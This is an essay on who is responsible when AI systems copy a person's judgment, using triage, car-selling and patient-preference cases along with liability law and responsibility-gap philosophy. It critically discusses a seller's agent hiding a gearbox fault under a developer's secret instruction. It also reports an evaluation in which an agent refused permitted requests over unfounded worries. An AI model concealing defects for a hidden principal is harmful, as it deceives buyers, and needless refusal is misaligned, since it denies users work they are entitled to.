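The army could instead give each medic a system that copies that medic. Thoma finds some support for this in liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and companies shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* similarly contrasts AI agents that serve as proxies for their users with agents that are more like off-the-shelf tools.

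Separate copies would reduce shared mistakes if each system also copied its medic's way of estimating the chances. But if the systems copy only the medics' priorities and leave the estimates to the same language model, all 2,000 will still make the same mistakes in those estimates.

Personal copies don't solve the problem of caution. If most medics prefer the certain rescue, faithful copies of each of them will save about as few people as 2,000 copies of one cautious medic. The army didn't choose that total, but it could have predicted it when it chose personal copies. Thoma thinks supporters of personal settings have overlooked this drawback.

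Separate copies can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who point out that each car owner might choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one. Medics' loyalty to their own units could have the same effect. A soldier benefits from it when hurt near their own unit's post but loses out when hurt near another unit's, so every soldier might be safer if all medics ignored units, a rule that only the army can make.

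Whether the army should make this choice depends partly on who bears the risk. As Thoma says, imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. Suppose 2,000 patients each prefer a gentler treatment with a slightly lower chance of survival. More of them will die, but each will have had the treatment they wanted, and a hospital shouldn't override them to save more lives. The medic doesn't have the same authority to apply their own attitude to risk to the stranger. So separate copies are a good answer for patients deciding about themselves, but in triage they mostly hide a policy that the army should have examined.

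### Developers as shadow principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the law professor Christina Lee (2025) argues that the companies behind personal agents also have a lasting influence on what the agents do, even though the owner seems to be in charge. Lee calls the developers who design, build and market an agent its "shadow principals". Unlike an ordinary principal, who tells the agent what to do, a shadow principal affects transaction after transaction while the agent appears to work only for its user. Lee describes this influence as extensive but incomplete, since users still give their own instructions. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had already used the same term for developers, platforms and advertisers in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

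In the seller case, a developer could exert this influence through a secret instruction to favour quick sales. The company that wrote the instruction has no obvious role under agency law. It doesn't seem to be a principal, because the AI agent isn't selling the car on its behalf. It also doesn't seem to be the owner's agent, because it never agreed to sell this car for the owner, although the Workday ruling suggests that some judges may define "agent" more broadly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee concludes that courts therefore lack a clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers.

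Lee would rework existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to take account of developers. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes requiring both developers and deployers to act in users' best interests within the task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. This would help a car owner whose agent secretly served someone else, but it would do little for the buyer, because an agent loyal to the owner might hide the gearbox fault more carefully.

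A more faithful copy leaves less room for a shadow principal on anything the data settle. An agent with data on 50 of the owner's sales needs little guidance from the company on how the owner haggles. But a system always meets cases that its data don't cover, and its developers decide what it does then.

### Choices the person copied may never see

Four design choices affect a stand-in system's decisions, however willing and honest the person copied may be.

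| Design choice | How it could change one of the cases |
|---|---|
| Which attributes to measure | If the profile leaves out loyalty to the unit, that loyalty can't put the stranger second. |
| Whose profile is the default | A new post follows the experienced medic's priorities until somebody changes the setting. |
| What to do when data are thin | If the patient never mentioned ventilators, the model can guess from what similar people chose or report that it doesn't know. |
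| When to decline | The seller's agent can refuse to publish the listing until the owner decides about the gearbox. |

By choosing which attributes to measure, developers partly choose what kind of person the system imitates. The experienced medic may be very loyal but also quick to pity frightened people. A profile built like those in the In the Moment programme could record the loyalty and omit the pity. The system would then be harsher than the medic, even if every number in the profile were accurate. The medic could fairly object that this isn't how they decide, and the developers would have to explain why they measured loyalty but not pity.

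Defaults matter most when nobody knows what the person would want. Thoma mentions one attractive principle, which is to use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when the person's own is unknown. But it can be hard to tell which option is cautious. A short trial of ventilation may seem cautious to the doctors but reckless to a patient who dreads machines. Whichever default a hospital sets, it takes a moral position on behalf of patients who left no evidence of what they would want.

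The rule for when a model declines to answer can change how many families get the wrong answer. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients. It is confident about 400, and right 92% of the time for those patients. For the other 600, it is right only 57% of the time. If it always answers, it makes 290 mistakes. If it answers only when confident, it makes 32 mistakes and leaves 600 decisions to families. If those families are right 68% of the time, they make 192 mistakes, for a total of 224. The rule therefore prevents 66 mistakes without making the model more accurate.

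An agent that declines too often is also a problem. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, which tested AI agents on 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes refused requests it had permission to carry out, citing worries about authorisation that the scenario gave no reason for. An agent is little help to someone selling a car if the owner has to approve every message. But the agent should clearly stop and ask the owner about a fault that will leave the buyer needing a new gearbox, and a company that didn't build it to do so is partly responsible for the concealment.

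### The law in December 2026

California has dealt most directly with the idea that the machine is to blame. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The Assembly approved the final form of the bill that created the section, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature gives the example of a system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendants might otherwise claim that the system's autonomy absolves them.

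The law stops makers, deploying institutions and users from using the AI as an excuse, but it doesn't determine which of them should pay. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The last of these defences could matter a great deal for stand-in systems. In the medic case, the developer could apparently try to blame the medic whom the AI copied. A court should be sceptical of this unless the medic knew how the army would use the profile.

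The European Union is about to put much more liability on makers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't at fault. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

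The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must adopt them by 9 December. Many will probably be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the rules, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

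In the patient case, the family could claim against the model's developer but would have to prove that the model was defective. Reed Smith explains that courts may presume a defect when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This presumption may not be enough here, because even an expert who fully understood the model couldn't check its prediction with the patient.

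The car buyer gets even less help. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and the buyer's loss is purely financial because the gearbox was already failing when the agent kept quiet about it. The buyer would have to rely on other law and most likely pursue the owner. Owners may have trouble passing the cost on. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover money an agent loses, and that the bank JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

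The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring them back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

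The AI Act mainly requires precautions and leaves compensation to other laws. It treats emergency patient triage as high-risk but exempts military systems, so it wouldn't cover the medic case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the high-risk duties on risk management, data and human oversight now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for others, so a hospital's triage software doesn't have to meet them yet. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, so a buyer in the EU should at least learn that the car owner's messages come from a machine.

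### What makers can foresee

Makers often reply that they couldn't have foreseen the particular case, since no developer knew that this soldier and this stranger would arrive together. *AB 316* (2025), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepts that systems that learn can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that this strains rules based on foreseeability.

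But makers can often predict that a kind of harm will happen to someone. Suppose a personal agent lets buyers test-drive a car alone, and one buyer in 1,000 steals it. A single owner might sensibly accept that risk for a quicker sale. If 5,000 owners use the agent once each, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the company should expect about five thefts, though it can't predict which owners will be the victims.

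A company isn't blameworthy just because it knows its agent will allow some thefts. The makers of a good vaccine also know that it will hurt a few people. Blame depends on whether the benefit was worth the risk, whether the people who bear the risk accepted it, and whether the company could easily have reduced it. For example, the company might easily prevent most of the thefts by having the agent ask buyers for identification.

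Nobody can know how often an AI system will behave in a way that has never been seen before. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The directive also includes a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time, though some countries limit or exclude it. Holding the manufacturer liable is a fair way to assign the cost, though not blame, because the manufacturer chose to sell a system that could behave unexpectedly.

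### Whether a faithful copy can be defective

A developer might also argue that the system worked perfectly because it ranked casualties as this medic would, which is what the army asked for.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, published in 2025, lists three kinds of defect in US product liability law. The first is a manufacturing defect, which usually means that an item departs from its intended design, so a faithful copy may not have one. The second is a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe. Building loyalty to one unit into a system looks like a design defect if the system is for a post that treats everyone. The third is a failure to warn people about a danger, and telling the junior medic only that the ranking follows "an expert's judgment" looks like an example.

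The Regulatory Review describes a proposal by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. This would cover a preference predictor trained on another patient's records. It is less clear whether it would cover the seller case, because the owner's emails accurately show how the owner sells cars and are flawed only as a guide to how people should sell cars.

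The EU's test is more helpful because it doesn't depend on what the customer ordered. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a warning can't by itself make an unsafe product safe. The stranger, who never asked for a faithful copy of anyone, could expect a fair chance of treatment from army triage. The developer can't answer a complaint about being denied that chance by showing that the system copied the medic faithfully. The developer has a better defence if it advised against measuring fidelity and the army insisted, but the army then has more to justify.

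### Whether individuals can hide behind institutions

If the army medical service is responsible, everyone else may feel excused, because the experienced medic only answered questions, the developers only met a specification, and the junior medic only followed the ranking. Thoma similarly warns that treating machines as proxies for high-level agents may absolve users of responsibility they feel or actually have.

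Thoma also thinks it can be unfair for designers and users to share responsibility. If designers respect users' caution, they can object to being held responsible for the extra deaths that follow across thousands of cases. If they make the system take more risk instead, a user can object to being held responsible for a choice they would never have made.

These objections are fair when someone has to answer for another person's decision, but people at different levels usually make different decisions. The army chose a policy for many posts, and the junior medic chose to follow one ranking while looking at a badly hurt stranger. The junior medic can be partly to blame for following the ranking without sharing any blame for the policy. The army is no less guilty if the junior medic was careless too, because responsibility, unlike compensation, isn't a fixed amount to be divided.

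Institutions also act through people. Some officer approved the medic's profile, and some engineer decided that the system would never decline to rank two casualties. If the army pays the stranger's family and asks nothing further, those two may never have to explain their decisions. The developer could store the name of whoever approved each setting with the profile, so that the family would know whom to ask.

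## Whether anyone is fully responsible

There is a responsibility gap only if we could find nobody who deserves the blame even with a complete record of what everyone did and knew. If nobody recorded which officer approved the experienced medic's profile, the stranger's family may never find out whom to blame, but that wouldn't be a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, compares this kind of problem to stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped the gum is to blame but is long gone.

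### Why there might be a gap

The idea that nobody may be responsible comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience put this practice in doubt, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict how such a machine will behave. He concluded that we must either give up these machines or accept that they will do harm for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher John Danaher called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), but it started a debate that is still going on.

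In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considered the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

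1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could control what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can't control or foresee what it does.
3. The system itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when a learning system does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

Few people dispute the third premise for today's systems. The handbook chapter argues that blaming something makes sense only if blame can affect it. It adds that being affected isn't enough, since a dog can feel a scolding but isn't morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

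The second premise is true of only some harms. In the original medic case, the army measured the medic's loyalty to the unit, so it could have predicted that the system would sometimes put a comrade ahead of a stranger who was more badly hurt.

Suppose, as a harder test of the argument, that the experienced medic has a habit nobody has noticed, including the medic. When two casualties look about equally hurt, the medic tends to go first to the one who is talking. A fully automatic system trained on thousands of the medic's past decisions picks up this habit. The developers test the system carefully, by the standards of the day, and find nothing wrong. The system then ranks a silent stranger behind a talking casualty who looks about equally hurt, and the stranger dies.

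### What copying a person changes

A faithful copy may narrow the gap in responsibility, because it is about as predictable as the person it copies. Developers can predict how the copy will handle a new kind of case by asking the medic, whereas with an ordinary learning system there is nobody to ask. If the army didn't have anyone ask the medic, it would have a weak claim that the ranking was unforeseeable.

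How much this helps depends on how well people predict themselves. Suppose the medic correctly predicts their own choice between two casualties 90% of the time, and the system matches the medic's real choice 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the medic's forecast will match the system's choice in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. That is useful, but the forecast would still be wrong almost one time in five. The medic also couldn't warn anyone about the hidden habit, and a more faithful copy would reproduce it more reliably.

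Copying a person's judgment may also widen the responsibility gap. A medic who ranks casualties in person both weighs the reasons and makes the choice, but a stand-in system separates the two. The experienced medic had the reasons but didn't choose, while the officer who installed the system chose to use it but never thought about these two casualties. Each may have done little wrong. Loyalty to one's unit does no harm at a post that treats only that unit, and the officer may have heard only praise for the medic.

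In the original case, this separation does very little to excuse the officer, whose job included finding out what priorities the army was copying and whether they suited the post. A gap in responsibility is much more plausible in the case of the hidden habit, because nobody knew about the habit and nobody who knew the medic's reasons made the decision.

### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the real problem is that too many people are responsible. By responsible he means answerable, which he thinks someone can be without being at fault. Someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

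Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do what you had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the death, so the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

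Kiener holds that many people are answerable for the silent stranger's death, including the engineers, the testers and the officer who approved the system. Each can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Having contributed only a little may weaken someone's duty to answer but doesn't remove it. The condition excludes people whose mistakes made no difference. If a second system with the same flaw was on standby but never used, its makers are not answerable for this death.

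The experienced medic contributed to the death, so whether they are answerable for it depends on whether they had an obligation to guard against it. A medic who agreed to be the model for a triage system probably did, but one who answered a researcher's questionnaire with no idea that the answers would be used on real casualties probably didn't. So Kiener's condition doesn't make people answerable just because a system copies them accurately.

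Kiener admits that this abundance causes its own problem. If 60 people are answerable, the family can't question them all, and picking three would be arbitrary.

One objection is that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, and explanations from many blameless people don't provide anyone to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed but missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but we don't call that a gap. He argues that once people have properly answered for the harm, it is unclear why blame would also be needed, unless their answers reveal that somebody was at fault.

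Kiener's reply is convincing in the case of the hidden habit. The family's anger would be natural, but if everyone really was careful, blaming any of them would be unjust. The reply is less satisfying when the harm is a massacre, because explanations alone seem a poor response. But this may be because it is hard to believe that an army could send out a machine capable of a massacre without anyone being at fault.

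### Whether AI adds anything new

The handbook chapter rejects the first premise's claim about control. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at the time, but is still responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows that it might kill civilians, even if nobody can say when or where.

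The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether the silent stranger's death was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the system would favour people who were talking, but most people have some bad habit that nobody has noticed, so anyone could have predicted that an experienced medic would have one too.

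If such a vague prediction were enough for blame, we could blame anyone who relied on another person's judgment. The driver with epilepsy knew about a specific danger and could have taken the bus, whereas the army in the hidden habit case knew only that people have flaws, and its alternative may have been a post with no skilled medic. So the comparison with the driver works well only for the original medic case, where the army knew about the loyalty.

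Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that there are responsibility gaps but denies that they are unique to AI or that AI creates them. Humans often don't know why they act as they do and invent reasons afterwards. The hidden habit fits this claim well, because the gap existed before the copy did. If the experienced medic had been at the post in person, the silent stranger would still have died, and the medic might have been just as blameless.

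But copying makes the flaw easier to find. Developers can test a system on thousands of pairs of invented casualties that differ only in whether one of them is talking, more than any human medic would have the time or patience to judge. Once such tests are well known and easy to run, a developer who skips them is negligent, and this closes the responsibility gap. In this respect, a copy may leave a smaller gap than the medic would.

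Gogoshin also doubts that blame does much good. She cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which in its early days fired workers for mistakes, so they hid small problems until these became big ones. The company then began to treat each reported problem as a chance to improve the process, and its cars became known for their reliability. An army could likewise thank junior medics for reporting odd rankings, and would probably learn about the hidden habit sooner. This is a good way to deal with honest mistakes, but a much worse way to deal with an officer who knew that the profile favoured one unit and kept quiet.

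### Volunteering to be responsible

If nobody is already responsible for an AI system's decision, perhaps someone can take responsibility for it. Gogoshin describes several versions of this idea. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for everything a military's autonomous machines do. Goetze thinks computer professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design. David Enoch argues that we have a duty to take responsibility for some things just outside our own agency, in what he calls its "penumbra".

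Suppose a colonel in the medical service signs a statement accepting responsibility for every ranking the system makes. The stranger's family then knows whom to ask, and the colonel has a strong reason to check the system before signing.

The usual objection is that responsibility can't be created just by declaring it. Kiener replies that the colonel was already answerable, along with many others. By volunteering, the colonel makes it fair for the family to demand an answer from one person, which solves the problem of picking three names out of 60. But this works only for answerability. A colonel who did nothing wrong can promise to explain, apologise and pay, but can't become guilty by signing a form. The colonel's signature also doesn't make an engineer who hid a failed test any less guilty.

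Enoch's idea may fit the experienced medic best. The ranking came from the medic's own habits, so it is about as close to the medic's agency as something can be without being part of it. A medic who heard about the death and said "That was the machine" would seem as callous as a lorry driver who shrugged. It would be better for the medic to meet the family and help find out what else the system had learned from the medic. The case for this is much weaker if the army secretly copied the medic's habits.

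### Tracing the harm back to whoever delegated

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack control and foresight but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. We blame drunk drivers for accidents they couldn't prevent at the time, because they chose to drink and drive. Porter argues that delegating to a machine is a similar choice. Under the *principal-proxy tracing principle*, the machine's actions are as attributable to the people who delegated to it as if they had acted themselves.

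The people who hand over the task on the day, the regulators who approved the system and the developers who set its limits all count as delegating. Starting something doesn't by itself make a person responsible for everything that follows. For example, someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter thinks delegation is different because the machine takes the person's place and acts with their authority.

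This principle covers the hidden habit because it applies even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. But the example of the drunk driver doesn't support that part of the principle. We blame drunk drivers because everyone knows that drinking makes accidents more likely, whereas nobody in the army knew about the habit.

Porter's principle mostly leaves out the person the system copies. Porter excludes a computer scientist whose discovery ends up in a system, because the scientist didn't set the system's limits for the task. A medic who only answered questions seems to be in the same position. A medic who reviewed the finished profile and approved it for the post would be much closer to a developer.

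A person can be open to judgment for a harm without being to blame for it. Porter says that people who delegate escape blame for an unforeseen harm only if they were not negligent, they considered moral matters such as who would bear the risks when they assessed them, and the purpose was good enough to justify those risks.

The army could meet all three conditions in the case of the hidden habit. Bringing skilled triage to a remote post is a good purpose, and the developers were careful. But the army would fail if it had never asked whether strangers would bear more of the risk than its own soldiers.

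The last condition is very strict. Porter imagines Jacinta, whose self-driving car hits a child while taking her to the supermarket. She wasn't clearly negligent, but Porter holds that she is to blame because convenience doesn't justify exposing other people to the risk. By the same reasoning, a car owner who uses a personal agent to avoid an afternoon of messages would be to blame for any harm it did to buyers, however unexpected. That seems too harsh, since we don't blame careful drivers for accidents that nobody could have expected, even if they were driving to the supermarket for convenience. Porter replies that a machine imposes a different kind of risk because nobody controls it directly. That is a good reason to take more care before delegating, but it doesn't show that a person who took that care is to blame.

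### Whether some gaps are welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A choice is tragic, in his sense, if two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. His standard example is triage, where a doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose sensibly and still feel that they failed the other. Following Williams, Danaher compares this to a conflict between desires. Someone who spends the summer on holiday in Aruba instead of taking up a fellowship in New York may still regret missing New York, whereas correcting a mistaken belief, such as a wrong date, leaves no similar regret.

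People deal with tragic choices in three ways. They can comfort themselves by pretending there was no conflict. They can take responsibility, which is honest but painful and exposes them to unfair blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who then suffers instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

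Delegating a decision to a machine could spare everyone from suffering over it, because a machine doesn't suffer. But this works only if people don't then look for a human to blame. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines. He also warns that people who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

One objection Danaher considers is that people are still responsible for deciding to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated them personally. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if every possible allocation would leave someone with a grievance. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field have done something sensible, and the arbitrator is responsible for how the field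 is divided.

The original medic case isn't a tragic choice. The stranger was worse hurt, and at a post that treats everyone, loyalty to a unit is hardly as strong an obligation as treating the worse hurt first. Danaher worries that people will call a choice tragic to avoid blame, and the army would be doing that if it used his argument here.

Danaher's argument does apply if the soldier and the stranger are equally hurt and equally likely to survive. Even then, the machine is meant to spare humans from bearing the choice, and a system that copies the experienced medic's priorities puts the choice back on the medic. If the army installs it at 2,000 posts, the medic may hear about hundreds of deaths that followed from their own values, which could be worse than making a few hard choices in person. A lottery would spare everyone more completely. Danaher replies that we sometimes want a machine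 to weigh reasons instead. But weighing can't settle the choice if the reasons are balanced, and if they favor one patient, the choice may not be tragic.

Danaher also suggests that it may sometimes be better to hide a system's trade-offs between values, because people who can see them will feel burdened by them. This would be a mistake in triage. The army can discover hidden patterns or unfair favoritism in the system's decisions only by examining how it makes them, and later patients' lives may depend on that.

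### A formal test

Whether someone is responsible often depends on what they believed when they acted. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a precise definition of responsibility that shows how. He designed it for AI systems, but it works for any agent. He assumes that the agent has control, and he treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame.

The definition has a causal condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns beliefs. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome, and if some other action would not have led to it by the same route.

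To meet the epistemic condition, there must be an alternative action a′ that the agent could have taken instead of a, such that one of these is true of outcome O:

1. Pr(O | a) > Pr(O | a′)
2. Pr(O | a) = Pr(O | a′), and Pr(a causes O) > Pr(a′ causes O)

The probabilities are those the agent assigned before acting. To be responsible, the agent must therefore have believed either that the alternative would make the outcome less likely, or that it would leave the outcome just as likely but make the agent less likely to cause it. The second clause covers cases like a firing squad of ten, where each member knows that the prisoner will die whatever they do. Without it, none of them would be responsible.

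Now suppose the army asks the experienced medic to take part. The medic can agree and say nothing, refuse, or agree and warn the army about their loyalty to their own unit. The table uses invented figures to show how likely the medic thinks it is that an outsider will die while waiting for treatment at the post. In every row, the medic agrees and says nothing, the army uses the profile, and an outsider dies because of it.

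| What the medic believes | Agree | Refuse | Agree and warn | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are only for a study | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |
| The army will use the profile, but would copy a fairer medic if this one refused, and would act on a warning | 30% | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Any other medic would be just as loyal, and the army would ignore a warning | 30% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
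| Any other medic would be more loyal, and the army would ignore a warning | 30% | 40% | 30% | No |
| Any other medic would be more loyal, but the army would act on a warning | 30% | 40% | 10% | Yes |

A medic's responsibility depends most on whether they believe the army will use the profile on real casualties. A medic who thinks the answers are only for a study isn't responsible, because none of the options seems to them to make any difference.

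"If I refuse, they'll just copy someone like me" is no excuse, as the third row shows. Refusing wouldn't make a death less likely, but the medic would no longer be its cause. "If I refuse, they'll copy someone worse" is an excuse only if the medic also believes a warning would be useless. In the last row, a single warning email would have cut the risk from 30% to 10%.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares what the agent did with the best alternative, a″, which is the one that makes the outcome least likely and, if there is a tie, is least likely to cause it:

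d = [Pr(O | a) − Pr(O | a″)] + α × [Pr(a causes O) − Pr(a″ causes O)]

The second bracket counts as zero if it is negative. The number α sets how much causing the outcome matters compared with making it more likely, and Beckers leaves its value open. Suppose α is 0.5, and the medic thinks agreeing has a 20% chance of causing a death and refusing has none. In the second row, d = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. In the third, d = 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A medic who thinks others would be just as loyal is therefore still responsible, but only a third as much as in the second row.

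The junior medic is also responsible if they think the stranger has a 60% chance of dying after waiting and a 20% chance if treated first. But they would be responsible even if the stranger were the less badly hurt of the two and waiting were the right decision, because making anyone wait usually lowers their chance of survival. So on this definition, nearly everyone who does triage is responsible for deaths they were right to risk. Kiener says something close to this about the lorry driver, and it is why Beckers keeps responsibility separate from blame.

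A more serious weakness is that the definition uses what people actually believed, even if they were careless. Suppose a medic knows that the army will use the profile but has never thought about their own loyalty, and assumes they treat everyone alike. This medic would put 10% in every column and so would not be responsible under the definition, like the medic who thought it was only a study. Most people would judge the two differently, because one had no way of knowing, while the other needed only to think about how they had treated their last few casualties. To capture that difference, the definition would have to use the probabilities a reasonably careful medic would have given.

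## When the copy is accurate and the judgment is wrong

After the stranger's death, the army asks the experienced medic whom they would have treated first. The medic answers honestly that it would have been the soldier. So the system copied the medic's judgment accurately, and several people may feel that this clears them of blame.

The claim that "the expert would have done the same" could clear the people involved as either a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that an act was permissible, so it would clear all of them at once. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason not to blame the person who did it. The claim gives the junior medic some excuse, because an expert's likely choice is evidence about which choice is right. That excuse is much weaker once the medic sees that the stranger is worse hurt, and almost worthless for an officer who approved the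 profile knowing how the expert treated outsiders.

### What fidelity can justify

If the medic had been at the post in person, "that's how I decide" would have explained the choice without justifying it. It's hard to see how a copy could have a better justification than the original. On this argument, the copy's accuracy matters only in choosing among permissible options. A friend who orders for you in a restaurant should pick the dish you like best, but may not take food from the next table because you would like it.

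Sometimes, though, a person's wishes help determine what is permissible. Withholding a ventilator may be right if the patient would have refused it, but terribly wrong if the patient wanted it. An accurate prediction of the patient's wishes can therefore help justify the doctors' decision, because the patient had the right to refuse treatment. The experienced medic never had the right to decide that outsiders matter less, so the army can't acquire that right by copying the medic.

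The car owner's habits can justify a high asking price, because the owner could ask any price they liked, but not the silence about the gearbox, which the owner had no right to choose.

### Whether disagreement leaves any standard

A defender of the triage programme could reply that nobody has a neutral way to decide which options are permissible. Experienced medics disagree about hard cases. If a panel of ethicists excludes one medic's loyalty, it replaces the view of someone who has worked under fire with that of people who probably haven't.

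DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) offers a way to test software without settling disagreements among experts. The method comes from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the edge of an organ. Researchers collect the boundaries that many experts draw, and count an algorithm as comparable to a human if its boundary falls within the range of theirs. DARPA planned to compare triage software with trusted humans in a similar way.

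The comparison with imaging is weaker than it looks, because an organ has an edge even when the edge is hard to see, and the experts' drawings are good evidence of where it is. If triage has no right answer, the spread of medics' decisions shows only how medics decide. If most medics in some earlier army had treated officers before privates, a system that did the same would have fallen well within the spread.

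The meaning of "no right answer" also matters. DARPA's announcement describes both problems with no "agreed upon right answer" and decisions where "no right answer exists", while McVay and colleagues describe decisions with "multiple right answers". If medics merely disagree, some of them may be wrong. If no answer is right, it is unclear why anyone should copy a trusted medic instead of tossing a coin. Most plausibly, several answers are right, but then others are wrong, and somebody has to work out which.

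Medics seem to limit how far a delegate's judgment may differ from their own. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Borders and colleagues on whom medics would delegate to. Medics accepted delegates who would take more or less personal risk than they would, within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own group. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should allow some variation on matters like risk, but treat some kinds of reasoning as unacceptable.

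A loyal medic could reply that the impartial medics are mistaken, and the number of medics on each side wouldn't show who is right. But governments and the medical profession have already taken a position on favouritism, so the army isn't choosing between two private opinions.

### What the rules of triage allow

The *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) allows priority in the order of treatment only for "urgent medical reasons". It protects wounded soldiers in wartime whichever side they fought on, so the rule applies between two soldiers of the same army as well as between a soldier and a prisoner. Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, similarly forbids any distinction among the wounded on grounds other than medical ones, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and sick persons*.

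The American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) similarly advises civilian doctors to base allocation policies on medical need, including urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life. It rejects policies based on social worth, patients' contribution to their own illness, or other non-medical characteristics.

These rules affect the attributes in the triage experiments very differently.

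| Attribute | How the rules bear on it |
|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | A patient's unit isn't a medical reason, so it can't justify priority. |
| Merit focus | Causing a crash isn't a medical reason either, and the AMA expressly rejects counting a patient's contribution to their illness. |
| Search or stay | The Convention requires armies both to search for the wounded and to care for them, so a medic's leaning can reasonably decide between the two. |
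| Personal safety | This mostly affects when a medic starts work and not which patient goes first, so the rule on priority leaves it largely open. |
| Volume of life | The AMA allows doctors to consider how likely a patient is to benefit, so some variation seems acceptable. |

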